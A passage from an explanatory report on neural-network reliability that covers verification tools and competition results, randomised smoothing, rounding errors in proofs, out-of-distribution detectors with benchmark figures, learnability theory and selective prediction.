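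α,β-CROWN, a verifier from a team led by the University of Illinois, applies this method, known as branch and bound, on graphics processors. The α refers to adjustable slopes. A ReLU unit also needs a line below it, and any line through the origin with a slope between 0 and 1 will do, so the program searches for the slopes that give the tightest final bound. The β refers to extra terms that bring the conditions from each split, such as "this unit is inactive", into the calculation. For small networks, α,β-CROWN can also pass the problem to an exact solver.

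### A guarantee from random noise

Randomised smoothing avoids analysing the network's units at all. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter developed its standard form in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019). The method adds random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to a picture many times, runs the network on every noisy copy, and returns the most common label. If that label has a probability of at least p under the noise, where p is above 50%, then the answer cannot change within a radius of

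R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹ is the probit function. The radius is a Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixel values.

The formula comes from the worst case, which is the network whose probability falls fastest among all those that give the label with probability p at this picture. That network has a flat boundary between this label and the others. Moving the picture a distance r straight towards the boundary lowers the probability to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ), which stays above 50% as long as r is less than R. For any other such network, the probability after a move of the same length is at least this high.

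Nobody can compute p exactly, so the method estimates it by sampling. Suppose σ is 0.5, pixel values run from 0 to 1, and 99,200 of 100,000 noisy copies get the label "dog". With 99.9% confidence, p is at least 99.1%, which gives a radius of about 1.18. If all 150,528 pixel values in an ImageNet picture change by the same amount, that amount must be smaller than 1.18/√150,528, or about 0.003, to stay within the radius, which is less than one step on the usual brightness scale of 0 to 255.

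The guarantee is statistical, with at most a 0.1% chance that the sampling produces an invalid certificate. At ten pictures a second, the rate in Lohn's calculation, that could mean up to 36 invalid certificates an hour. But if all 100,000 copies get the same label, lowering the allowed failure chance from one in a thousand to one in a billion reduces the radius only from 3.8σ to 3.5σ. The running time is a bigger obstacle, since each picture needs 100,000 runs of the network.

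Smoothing works for networks too large for exact verification, but it reduces accuracy because the network has to recognise objects through heavy noise. Cohen and colleagues reported that 49% of ImageNet test pictures were both correctly labelled and certified at a radius of 0.5. The certificate applies only to the smoothed classifier, not to the original network run once on the clean picture.

### The verification competitions

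The results of VNN-COMP, an annual competition, are the best evidence of what verifiers can do. The organisers run all the tools on rented computers of equal cost. A correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, a wrong answer loses 150, and running out of time scores nothing. The 2025 edition had 16 regular and 9 extended benchmarks, and seven tools finished.

The table shows the results on the 2,699 questions of the regular benchmarks, in order of final rank. Not every tool entered every benchmark. The organisers made two counts of wrong answers, first checking each counterexample exactly and then allowing a tolerance of 10⁻⁶ for rounding.

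| Tool | Questions solved | Share | Wrong, exact check | Wrong, with tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,575 | 95.4% | 0 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 2,437 | 90.3% | 5 | 17 |
| PyRAT | 2,092 | 77.5% | 0 | 2 |
| CORA | 1,872 | 69.4% | 2 | 20 |
| NNV | 1,101 | 40.8% | 0 | 19 |
| nnenum | 1,596 | 59.1% | 0 | 0 |
| SobolBox | 1,439 | 53.3% | 55 | 437 |

SobolBox searches for counterexamples by sampling, and its developer acknowledges that its claims to have found none aren't proofs.

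α,β-CROWN's 95.4% overstates its ability, because 1,080 of the questions come from one benchmark of tiny networks that classify sentences. A language model first turns each sentence into 30 numbers, and the proof covers only the small network that takes these numbers as input. All 124 questions that α,β-CROWN failed to solve were about image networks. The next table gives its results on six benchmarks, the last two from the extended track.

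| Benchmark | Parameters per network | Inputs that can vary | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classification | 4,000 | 30 | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| CIFAR-100 pictures | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 129 of 200 |
| TinyImageNet pictures | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 175 of 200 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 125 of 200 |
| VGG-16 on ImageNet | 138 million | up to 150,528 | 18 of 18 |

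Size alone doesn't explain why some networks are hard to verify. VGG-16 is by far the largest network, yet α,β-CROWN solved all its questions, some of which allow changes to only a single pixel. When the allowed changes are small, most ReLU units stay either active or inactive throughout the region, so the verifier has few cases to split. The Relusplitter benchmark tests this by rewriting a network to compute the same function with more units that can switch, which makes the same property harder to prove. α,β-CROWN solved 171 of 220 such questions. The vision transformers are small but hard to verify, because they use operations that are harder to bound than ReLU and because their benchmark excludes the easy questions.

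The 2026 edition was larger, with 13 tools competing on 24 regular and 6 extended benchmarks (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, 2026). α,β-CROWN won again, solving 3,164 of 3,373 regular questions (93.8%) and giving one wrong answer. Some benchmarks were new, so the slightly lower share doesn't mean the tool got worse.

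SuperSimple, a deliberately basic newcomer, searches for a counterexample and then tries linear bounds without splitting. It solved 1,551 questions, so nearly half the regular track needed no elaborate method, although 14 of its other answers were wrong. Vibecheck, another newcomer, came second with 3,108, and the organisers recorded no wrong answers from it. Its developers built it in two months with Anthropic's Claude Code, mostly using the model Opus 4.8.

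A verifier is a program that can contain bugs, whether a person or an AI wrote it. Agate, an early version of another new tool, gave 955 wrong or unsupported answers, which its developer attributes in part to a last-minute bug in the code that writes out counterexamples. In the long term, the organisers want to require a tool that reports no counterexample exists to supply a proof that a separate program can check. Who wrote the verifier would then matter much less. CompCert's proof is already machine-checked in this way, but competition results still depend on trusting each tool unless another one finds a counterexample.

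### When rounding breaks a proof

Many verification methods assume exact real numbers, but computers round their results. In the common 32-bit format, numbers near 100 million are 8 apart, so the computer rounds 100,000,000 + 1 back to 100,000,000. Subtracting 100,000,000 then gives 0, whereas subtracting first and then adding 1 gives 1. A theorem about the real-number formula may therefore be false for the program that runs, and two processors that add in a different order may get different results.

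Jia and Rinard showed in 2020 that an attacker can exploit this. They found inputs that changed a network's answer within regions where a verifier had reported that none existed.

The same problem arose in the 2025 competition, where Kaulen and colleagues found counterexamples that broke the required property on one machine but not on another. They therefore counted wrong answers twice, once with an exact check and once with a tolerance. One benchmark, proposed by the α,β-CROWN team, contains hidden counterexamples to catch false proofs. α,β-CROWN produced a counterexample for all 50 of its questions, while NeuralSAT reported proofs for 12 of them and CORA for 18. Under the exact check, both the counterexamples and the conflicting proofs earned points. With the tolerance, the number of wrong answers rose by exactly 12 for NeuralSAT and 18 for CORA.

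NNV had a similar result on CIFAR-100. It reported proofs for 190 of the 200 questions, while α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 29, so at least 19 questions had contradictory answers. NNV came first on that benchmark under the exact check but scored zero with the tolerance. One reason may be that NNV uses a statistical method for larger networks, which gives only probabilistic guarantees.

For 2026 the organisers specified the software that replays each counterexample. The input must satisfy the property's input conditions exactly. If the output breaks the property only within a tolerance of 10⁻⁴, the tool still earns its points, but the counterexample can't be used to refute another tool's proof. The rule is fair to competitors, but some false proofs near the boundary may go uncounted.

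Engineers can reduce the risk by requiring a margin. If they can show that rounding changes each score by less than 0.001, a proof that the top score leads by at least 0.002 guarantees that it is also the highest in the running program. PyRAT instead accounts for rounding in its bounds when it runs on an ordinary processor. Rounding makes proofs harder to obtain but doesn't rule them out. The lack of a suitable property to prove is a more basic problem.

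### No specification for "pedestrian"

The natural property to prove about a perception network would be "if the picture shows a pedestrian, the output is 'pedestrian'". A verifier needs "the picture shows a pedestrian" written as an exact condition on pixel values, but a program that could check such a condition could already recognize pedestrians without the network.

Researchers therefore prove substitute properties. The most common proof is a robustness certificate, which shows that changing each pixel value by at most ε can't alter the network's label for a picture. Ladner and colleagues report results for networks trained to make such proofs easier. Certified accuracy is the share of test pictures that the network labels correctly and for which the verifier proves robustness. The last column gives the share of checks that α,β-CROWN hadn't finished after 1,000 seconds.

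| Pictures | Largest change, ε | Accuracy | Certified accuracy | Unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet | 1/255 | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |

Networks that are easy to certify are much less accurate. The network built for changes of 8/255 mislabels 43% of unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures, compared with about 5% for the ordinary 200-layer network that Jo and Bengio tested. The certified region is also tiny compared with a natural shift. Darkening a picture by 10% changes its brightest pixels by about 25 steps out of 255, well outside even the largest region in the table. A new hospital's stain or a foggy street would change a picture far more.

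Some benchmarks use a few numbers to describe a more natural change. In one, the camera moves or turns slightly in front of a scanned room, and the property covers every picture it could take along the way. This is closer to what a robot encounters, but the movements are as small as a hundredth of a millimetre. In another, a second neural network generates pictures of a car at a given distance, and the verifier checks that the distance estimated from the picture matches. The specification is easy to write because the input is five numbers instead of thousands of pixels. But the proof covers only pictures the generator can produce, and a generator trained on clear days may never produce fog.

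### Certificates on wrong and unfamiliar inputs

A certificate does not establish whether the label is right, but stable answers might still be right more often. Franco, Lorenz and colleagues tested this in *Understanding ReLU Network Robustness Through Test Set Certification Performance*, using photographs of German traffic signs from ten classes. They used four small networks with accuracies between 85% and 93%, and rejected any answer that failed certification.

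This worked fairly well for familiar pictures. In a typical case, requiring a small certified region reduced accepted wrong answers from about 8% of pictures to 2%, and accepted correct answers from about 90% to 80%. About 1 in 40 accepted answers was then wrong, down from 1 in 12. Such a filter could help a system that can wait for the check and hand rejected pictures to a person. On the largest network, checking a single region size took an average of about 1.2 seconds per picture.

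The filter got worse as the pictures changed. Franco and colleagues measured its quality with the AUC, which here is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer stays certified over a larger region than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 50% is no better than a coin toss. The table gives the results for their best network.

| Test pictures | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 90.8% | 87.7% |
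| Blurred | 85.7% | 82.4% |
| Rotated by up to 30° | 71.9% | 77.2% |
| Rescaled | 38.6% | 54.4% |

The network got most of the rescaled signs wrong. Its certificates were least useful on these signs, where a warning was most needed, because they hardly distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

Franco and colleagues also proved that certificates become easier to obtain far from the training data. Their theorem builds on the proof by Hein and colleagues that, once the scaled input αx has reached its last linear region, the lead of the top class grows in proportion to α. Take the lead of class k over another class t. Changing every input value by at most ε can reduce it by at most

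ε × (sum of |vₖ − vₜ| over all inputs),

where vₖ and vₜ are the fixed weights of the two classes in that region. The lead grows with α and this sum doesn't, so the certified ε grows in proportion to α too, as long as the inputs stay in the region. An input that resembles nothing in the training data can therefore have a valid certificate covering an enormous set.

Franco and colleagues acknowledge that, like Hein's theorem, this doesn't directly cover ordinary pictures, so they also tested whether certificates can tell traffic signs from unrelated photographs. They compared the certificates with four OOD detectors, which score how unlike the training data an input is. The table gives the AUC for separating signs from CIFAR-10 photographs.

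| Training method | Certificates | Four OOD detectors |
|---|---|---|
| With noise added | 60.4% | 60.9% to 67.1% |
| With one-step attacks | 57.9% | 61.4% to 66.9% |
| With many-step attacks | 55.4% | 54.1% to 73.8% |
| With examples of unrelated pictures | 18.9% | 97.7% to 99.9% |

In the last row, the network had learned from unrelated pictures to recognize inputs that don't belong, and the detectors worked almost perfectly. The certificates failed badly. Their AUC of 18.9% means that the verifier usually certified a larger region around an unrelated photograph than around a real sign. Franco and colleagues suggest that this training made the network's output smoother on unrelated pictures, so the top label rarely changed there.

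The result didn't hold in every case. For a plain convolutional network trained on handwritten digits, certificates separated the digits from Japanese characters about as well as the detectors did (87.1%, compared with 85.3% to 92.0%). The networks were also small, and the verifier may have missed some valid certificates because its bounds were approximate. Even so, a certificate isn't reliable evidence that an input is familiar.

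### Choosing networks that agree

Amir and colleagues instead use proofs to choose between trained networks. D'Amour and colleagues found that networks trained on the same task with the same data can behave differently on unfamiliar inputs. Amir and colleagues assume that correct answers are more alike than wrong ones, so networks that agree across a set of inputs are more likely to be right on those inputs. A verifier can measure this agreement for every input in the set without being given any correct answers.

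The procedure has four steps:

1. Train several networks independently and choose the set of inputs on which the final network will have to work.
2. For each pair, find the largest difference between their outputs anywhere in the set. To do this, join the two networks into one and ask the verifier whether the difference can reach some value α. If it can, try a larger value, and if not, a smaller one, halving the remaining range each time.
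3. Give each network a disagreement score, which is the average of its largest differences from the others.
4. Remove the quarter of the networks with the highest scores, recalculate, and repeat until the scores are nearly equal or a set number of rounds is over.

For example, suppose that the outputs of networks A and B never differ by more than 1, those of A and C differ by up to 9, and those of B and C by up to 8. The scores are 5 for A, 4.5 for B and 8.5 for C, so C is removed first. The amount of computation grows quickly with the number of candidates. Ten networks form 45 pairs, and each pair needs several verifier runs on a network about twice the original size.

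Amir and colleagues tested this on arithmetic and on three control tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, driving a car out of a valley and managing internet traffic. The traffic task is the most realistic, because its network, Aurora, trains only on synthetic data but has to work on real connections. The arithmetic networks had to handle numbers outside their training range. Amir and colleagues report that the networks left at the end generalised well in all four cases, and that the method selected better networks than gradient-based searches for disagreement or estimates of the networks' uncertainty did.

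These results are the most direct use of proofs against OOD error, but they prove only that the networks agree. Inferring that the networks are also correct requires assuming that they fail in different ways, and training can make them fail in the same way. Wen and colleagues misled a network with the extra input x⁴, and ten networks like it might agree closely and all be wrong. A shortcut in shared training data could have the same effect, and D'Amour's ImageNet networks shared most of their loss of accuracy on pixelated pictures.

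The four tasks also suit the method because their inputs are short lists of numbers with known ranges. For a camera, the set of inputs would have to include every street picture the car might encounter, and describing that set in pixels is as hard as specifying a pedestrian. If the set were all possible pictures, nearly all of it would be noise, and two good networks could score badly because they disagree about noise.

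## Can a system recognise inputs it was not trained for?

A system could avoid many errors by detecting unfamiliar inputs and not relying on the network's answers for them. An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector scores each input and flags it if the score passes a threshold. Developers can add most detectors to a trained network without retraining it. In the standard tests, a picture counts as unfamiliar only if it shows something that isn't on the network's list of classes, such as a car when every class is an animal, so a known animal in fog doesn't count.

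### Four scores

An image classifier turns a picture x into a list of numbers z, called features, and its last layer turns the features into a score sₖ for each class k. Two of the most common detectors use the class scores and two use the features. In the formulas below, a higher value means a less familiar input.

Maximum softmax probability (MSP), the usual baseline, is the network's confidence in its top class. Low confidence counts as a sign of unfamiliarity, so the detector's score is

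1 − max over k of [e^(sₖ) / (e^(s₁) + … + e^(s_K))],

where K is the number of classes. The energy score uses the same class scores but doesn't divide by their total:

E(x) = −log(e^(s₁) + … + e^(s_K)).

The difference matters because softmax depends only on the gaps between class scores. Suppose a network that tells cats from dogs gives one picture the scores 8 and 4, and another the scores 4 and 0. Its softmax confidence is 98.2% for both. The energies are −8.02 and −4.02, so the energy score rates the second picture as less familiar, reflecting its lower scores for both animals. Neither method is reliable far from the training data, where a ReLU network's top score can grow without limit.

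The Mahalanobis detector measures how far the features lie from the nearest class:

M(x) = min over c of (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c),

where μ_c is the average of the training features for class c, and Σ describes how the features vary and correlate within classes. If one feature has a standard deviation of 1 and another, uncorrelated with it, a standard deviation of 3, then moving 3 units from the class average adds 9 to the score along the first feature but only 1 along the second.

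Nearest-neighbour distance doesn't assume that each class forms a neat cloud. The detector stores the features of the training pictures, scales them all to length 1, and computes

D(x) = ‖z − z₍ₖ₎‖,

where z₍ₖ₎ is the k-th closest stored example. Using the k-th instead of the very closest makes the score less sensitive to a single odd training picture.

### Results on OpenOOD

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the same measure as the AUC that Franco and colleagues used for certificates. Here it is the chance that a randomly chosen unfamiliar input gets a higher score than a randomly chosen familiar one. The false-positive rate at 95% recall (FPR@95) is the share of familiar inputs flagged by mistake when the threshold is set to catch 95% of unfamiliar inputs.

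Researchers also use FPR@95 for a different quantity. They set the threshold so that the system accepts 95% of familiar inputs, then report the share of unfamiliar inputs it also accepts. The two numbers can differ for the same detector, so anyone comparing papers has to check which one each paper reports.

OpenOOD is the main shared benchmark. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) compares about 40 methods, mainly by AUROC. It divides the unfamiliar pictures into "near" and "far" groups. For CIFAR-10, the near group contains photographs of other objects, and the far group contains digits, textures and scenes.

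| Detector | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 88.0% | 90.7% | 76.0% | 85.2% |
| Energy | 87.6% | 91.2% | 75.9% | 89.5% |
| Mahalanobis | 84.2% | 89.7% | 55.4% | 74.3% |
| Nearest neighbour | 90.6% | 93.0% | 71.1% | 90.2% |

The gap between near and far inputs looks much larger for ImageNet than for CIFAR-10, partly because Zhang and colleagues grouped the ImageNet test sets by how difficult they were for detectors. They did this because ImageNet's thousand classes are so varied that it was hard to say which objects were "near" them.

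No method performed best on every benchmark. A detector called Gram, which compares correlations among features, scored only 61.7% on the near ImageNet pictures. In *ICONIC-444* (2026), which introduces a data set of 3.1 million images, the same method scored 88.1% on near inputs. Its false-positive rate there rose from 35.7% at the 95% setting to 54.6% at the stricter 99% setting, so a safety requirement above 95% can add many false positives.

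The detectors look worse on FPR@95 than on AUROC. On the far ImageNet pictures, *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026) lists rates of 51% for MSP, 38% for energy and 63% for Mahalanobis. A detector with an AUROC of nearly 90% can therefore still flag more than a third of familiar pictures.

These figures are for ResNet-50, an old network. Newer detectors use models such as CLIP. A detector can add "negative" labels for other things to the written labels for the known classes, then compute what share of the picture's total similarity to all the labels falls on the known ones. *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) reports an AUROC of 96.7% for such a method on Textures, one of the far ImageNet sets, where MSP with ResNet-50 scores 82.4%. It reports 84.2% on NINCO, one of the near sets. Textures are hardly new to a model trained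 on web pictures, so this mainly tests whether the model can tell that a picture is outside a given list.

### Unfamiliar pictures inside ImageNet

Most benchmarks take their unfamiliar pictures from a different collection, so a detector may succeed by responding to a difference in photographic style. Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) avoided this in *Fi-ImageNet-1k* by using mislabelled pictures from ImageNet itself. They reviewed 2,597 validation pictures that an earlier relabelling project hadn't assigned to any ImageNet class, and kept 655 that clearly showed something outside the thousand classes. One showed a Denison barb, a small freshwater fish, originally labelled "electric ray".

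The study tested 21 detectors on eight image classifiers, with each detector's threshold set to accept 95% of familiar pictures. The best combination, a large recent network with a variant of the Mahalanobis score, accepted 64.4% of unfamiliar pictures. With ResNet-50, the best detector accepted 80.2% of them. Mahalanobis variants that first scaled the features to length 1 did best on six of the eight classifiers, although the plain version had done worst of the four detectors on OpenOOD.

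This test is harsher than ordinary use because every picture in it had already misled the people who labelled ImageNet. But a deployed classifier could easily confuse an unknown species with a similar known one, and better networks reduced the problem only modestly.

### Learning the test set instead of novelty

Some developers tune a detector using examples of unfamiliar inputs. They normally check it on other pictures from the same unfamiliar data set, which shows that the detector hasn't memorised individual pictures, but it may still have learned to recognise that one data set. In *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty*, Lee and Kang (2026) measured this by fitting detectors on several unfamiliar data sets and testing them on another.

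Their baseline uses no unfamiliar data. It computes the squared Mahalanobis distance d_c from the input to every class c, then combines the smallest distance with the variance of all of them:

score = log(min d_c) − log(Var d_c).

The table compares its AUROC with that of two fitted detectors, averaged over 11 ImageNet networks and six CIFAR-100 designs. "Same source" means the fitting included other pictures from the test data set.

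| Detector | ImageNet, same source | ImageNet, new source | CIFAR-100, same source | CIFAR-100, new source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fitting | 89.1% | 89.1% | 80.8% | 80.8% |
| Linear fit to 13 summary measures | 92.1% | 90.2% | 85.2% | 80.4% |
| Linear fit to all features | 98.9% | 91.7% | 94.5% | 74.7% |

On ImageNet, about three quarters of the largest apparent gain disappeared when the unfamiliar pictures came from a new source. On CIFAR-100, the detector that looked best did worse than one with no fitting. This is the same shortcut problem that the detectors are meant to protect against. Choosing a single constant on OpenOOD's designated validation set did not inflate results in this way, so this problem is not a reason to doubt the ordinary results for lightly tuned detectors.

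### A million inputs

The usefulness of an alarm depends on how common unfamiliar inputs are, which AUROC and FPR@95 don't take into account. Suppose 1 input in 10,000 is OOD, and a detector catches 95% of these while flagging 5% of normal inputs. A million inputs would then give the following results.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 100 OOD inputs | 95 | 5 |
| 999,900 normal inputs | about 50,000 | about 950,000 |

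Only about one alarm in 527 is true. At ten pictures a second, the rate in Lohn's calculation, a false alarm would occur every two seconds on average. For half of the alarms to be true, the detector would have to flag only about 1 normal input in 10,500.

The assumed 5% false-alarm rate is also optimistic. At the energy score's 38% rate on far ImageNet pictures, there would be about 380,000 false alarms. The best detector on the mislabelled ImageNet pictures flags only 5% of familiar inputs, but it would catch only about 36 of the 100 unfamiliar ones.

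Benchmarks hide this problem because they contain so many unfamiliar inputs. One of OpenOOD's tests uses 45,000 ordinary ImageNet pictures and 49,000 unfamiliar ones. In use, the proportion of unfamiliar inputs can change suddenly. If 10% of a million inputs were unfamiliar, the same 95% detection rate and 5% false-alarm rate would give 95,000 true alarms and 45,000 false ones, so about two alarms in three would be right. A detector may therefore be more useful for showing that conditions have changed over the last hour than for judging one picture.

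### Why an unfamiliar picture can have a high likelihood

A generative model can give unfamiliar pictures a higher likelihood than pictures of the kind it was trained on. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) found that models trained on the photographs of CIFAR-10 did this with pictures of house numbers. A developer might expect the opposite, because a generative model learns the distribution of the training pictures, p(x), and so seems better suited than a classifier to recognising unfamiliar ones.

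This can happen even if the model is perfect, because likelihood here is a density, and the point of highest density need not resemble a typical example. A CIFAR-10 picture consists of 3,072 numbers. Suppose that in the training pictures each number independently followed a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The log-likelihood of a picture would be

constant − ½ × (x₁² + … + x₃₀₇₂²).

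In a typical training picture, the squared pixel values add up to about 3,072. In a uniformly grey picture, they are all 0, so its log-likelihood is about 1,536 higher. Yet the chance of drawing anything close to uniform grey is practically zero. Pictures with the same average but half the contrast would also have a higher log-likelihood than the training pictures, by about 1,152. Real photographs don't have independent pixels, but pictures of house numbers are smoother and vary less than CIFAR-10 photographs, which fits the same explanation.

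Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, add that p(x) is the wrong quantity. The probability that x is OOD depends on the ratio

p(x given OOD) / p(x),

and p(x) alone doesn't determine it. In their example, familiar inputs follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and unfamiliar ones a normal distribution with mean 2, both with variance 1. A perfect model of the familiar inputs flags values far from 0 in either direction, which gives an AUROC of 85.5%. Simply flagging large values gives 92.1%. A model whose mean is wrongly placed far to the left produces that better ranking, although it describes the familiar data terribly.

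Li and colleagues found the same conflict with real features. They took the model behind the Mahalanobis score for ResNet-50 on ImageNet and gradually replaced its estimate of the features' variation with a cruder one. As they did, the model fitted familiar data steadily worse but got steadily better at detecting unfamiliar data.

### When detection can't be learned

Flagging large values is best in that example only because the unfamiliar inputs have a mean of 2. If their mean were −2, the best rule would flag small values instead. The familiar training data are the same in both cases, so no amount of them can show which rule to choose.

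Fang and colleagues developed this kind of argument into a general theory in 2022. They call detection learnable if some training procedure, given enough familiar examples, gets arbitrarily close to the best available rule for every pair of familiar and unfamiliar distributions under consideration. They proved that detection is not learnable in general when familiar and unfamiliar inputs can overlap.

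A detector can fail even when familiar and unfamiliar inputs don't overlap. Suppose familiar inputs lie between 0 and 1, unfamiliar ones lie outside that range, and the detector can use only one threshold. It needs to flag values above 1 if the unfamiliar inputs are large and values below 0 if they are small, but the training data can't show which they will be. A detector with two thresholds avoids this choice by flagging everything outside the range.

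*On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024) proves a strict version of this for a simplified setting. If detection has to work for every separated pair of distributions, the available rules must include every possible rule, except perhaps the one that flags everything. No network of fixed size meets that condition for continuous inputs. Such a network could still succeed on a narrower family of distributions, as the two-threshold detector does when familiar inputs always fill one unbroken range.

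Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, show that several of the negative results become positive under a weaker definition, non-uniform learnability, which lets the number of training examples needed depend on the case. Uniform learnability requires one number to be enough for every case. For example, if a gap separates unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones, a detector can flag anything too far from its training examples. The smaller the gap, the more examples it needs, so no single number works for all gaps, but some number works for each. A developer who doesn't know the gap therefore can't tell whether the training set is large enough.

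### Do these scores measure unfamiliarity?

Li and colleagues make the more basic objection that the popular detectors measure the wrong thing. MSP and energy measure whether the network is uncertain which label to choose, while Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour scores measure whether the features are unusual. Neither measurement is the same as determining whether the input came from a different distribution, and classifiers are not trained to learn features that would reveal such a difference.

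In one experiment, a network learned to distinguish aeroplanes, cats and trucks with 95% accuracy and was then shown dogs. Its features for dogs almost entirely overlapped with those for cats, because the task had not required it to tell the two apart. The Mahalanobis score separated dogs from the training classes with an AUROC of 53.7%, barely better than guessing.

Uncertainty can also be high on familiar inputs. Many ordinary ImageNet pictures contain objects from several classes, so uncertainty about the label is appropriate. In tests by Li and colleagues, uncertainty scores separated these pictures from unfamiliar ones with an AUROC of only about 60%.

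Adding an "anything else" class to a network helps it recognise unfamiliar inputs if the training examples for that class resemble those inputs. Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the "anything else" examples. It recognised bottles and cans as unfamiliar but not hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines.

The main defence of existing detectors is that they work reasonably well in practice, despite the pessimistic theory. Garov and Chaudhuri, for instance, take this view. A score can be useful without measuring the right quantity, as long as it tends to rise on unfamiliar inputs. An AUROC of about 90% on the far ImageNet pictures shows that some scores do. The defence is much weaker for pictures close to the known classes.

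Another approach is to train larger networks on broader data, so that they learn more features that might distinguish a new object. Li and colleagues agree that this helps. But when they used a large network trained on web-scale data, even a linear classifier trained on both familiar and unfamiliar pictures scored more than 5 points below a perfect AUROC on a difficult test set. They call this error irreducible, which is slightly too strong, because a non-linear detector might use the same features better.

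Lee and Kang's results suggest that missing information is often a smaller problem than not knowing in advance which features will matter. Their linear fit reached 98.9% on ImageNet when it was fitted using pictures from the same unfamiliar source, so the features contained nearly everything needed to separate those data sets. This supports the central criticism, but detectors designed for a known list of likely unfamiliar inputs could still work.

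### A new class or a likely mistake

An ordinary classifier always mislabels an input from a new class, but most of the failures described earlier involved known classes. At the new hospital in WILDS, the tumour-detecting network was wrong on 29.7% of tissue patches, although the two possible labels were the same as in training. A perfect new-class detector would flag none of these patches, while a perfect detector of distribution shift would flag them all, including the 70% that the network labels correctly. To prevent the errors without rejecting correct answers, a detector would have to flag only the 29.7% that the network gets wrong.

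Maximum softmax probability (MSP) makes more sense for detecting errors than for detecting out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, because uncertainty between known labels is a good reason to expect a mistake. Zhang and colleagues ran a version of the OpenOOD benchmark in which the familiar set also included blurred, restyled and newly collected pictures of known classes. Detectors had to accept these pictures and still flag new classes, which was significantly harder for every method they tried.

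Training a network to recognise unfamiliar inputs can make it less accurate on altered versions of familiar ones. Li and colleagues used a method called outlier exposure, which trains a network to be uncertain about a large set of pictures from outside its known classes. This improved detection of new classes on most tests, but reduced accuracy on altered pictures of known classes by over 10%.

*DEM* (Katz, Levy and colleagues, 2024) describes a detector for aircraft systems that tries to identify individual wrong answers. Like randomised smoothing, it runs the network on many slightly altered copies of an input. If enough copies get the same label as the original, the system accepts the answer. Otherwise, it passes the input to a person. Developers set a separate threshold for each class, using correctly labelled pictures and adversarial versions of them.

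Katz and colleagues report that for some classes the method detects adversarial inputs well enough to meet aerospace requirements. Testing alone can't show that the method meets the strictest requirements, which is also true of conventional software. Tests on adversarial inputs also don't show how the method handles a new class or camera. Franco and colleagues found that stable answers were poor evidence that an input was familiar, so agreement among the copies could be misleading in those cases.

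### Error against rejection rate

A system that may decline to answer needs two measures, because it can always reduce its errors by answering less often. The rejection rate is the share of inputs it declines, and the selective error rate is the share of the answers it gives that are wrong. Plotting one against the other shows how many more inputs the system must decline to reach a lower error rate.

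Suppose a network is wrong on 68 of 1,000 patches at a familiar hospital, as in WILDS, and that rejecting its 100 least certain answers removes 40 of the errors. The error rate among the remaining answers is then 28/900, or 3.1%. At the new hospital, the network is wrong on 297 of 1,000 patches. Even if all 100 rejected answers were wrong, 197 errors would remain among 900 answers, or 21.9%. To reach 3.1%, a perfect error detector would have to reject about 274 answers, and a realistic one many more. Even good abstention can therefore make up for a large loss of accuracy only by rejecting a large share of the answers.

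The right threshold for rejecting an input depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than having a person check the input. If it is 50 times worse, the system should reject whenever the chance of an error is above 2%. This requires a trustworthy estimate of that chance, but networks tend to be overconfident on the inputs where the estimate matters most.

The best detector can also change with the rejection rate. Meiri, Dubin and colleagues (2025), in *Out-Of-Distribution Is Not Magic*, tested detectors on internet traffic, where new applications keep appearing. Raising the rejection rate from 10% to 30% improved the detection of unknown traffic by up to 60%, while false detections rose by less than 10% in some cases. The most effective method differed between settings, so a developer should compare detectors at a rejection rate acceptable for the system.

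That rate may be zero. Lohn says a flag is directly useful only if the system has a safe alternative to acting on the network's answer. A driver-assistance system can hand control to an alert driver, and some systems can give more weight to another sensor. A car without a steering wheel can't hand control to a sleeping passenger, so it has to swerve or stay on course even when the scene is unfamiliar. Lohn also cites military systems that have lost contact with their operators and cyber defences that must act faster than a person could. An OOD detector doesn't show how the network will behave on the inputs it flags, so developers of systems without a safe alternative still have to find out how often the network will be wrong on those inputs.

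## Can the error on unfamiliar inputs be bounded?

A developer who can't tell which inputs a network will get wrong may still be able to bound how many it gets wrong. Any such bound depends on how far the distribution in use, Q, can differ from the training distribution, P. The simplest bounds assume covariate shift, in which the frequencies of inputs change but the network still gets the same inputs right.

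### Two simple bounds

Let e(x) be 1 if the network's answer to x is wrong and 0 if it is right. If no input becomes more than w times as frequent, then

error under Q = Σ q(x) e(x) ≤ w × Σ p(x) e(x) = w × error under P.

If the test error is 1% and w = 10, the error in use is at most 10%. In the fruit-sorting example, dim pictures went from 5% of the total to 50%, so w was 10. The test error was 2.9%, which gives a bound of 29%, while the actual error in the kitchen was 11%. The bound is higher than the actual error because it allows for all the test errors being on dim pictures.

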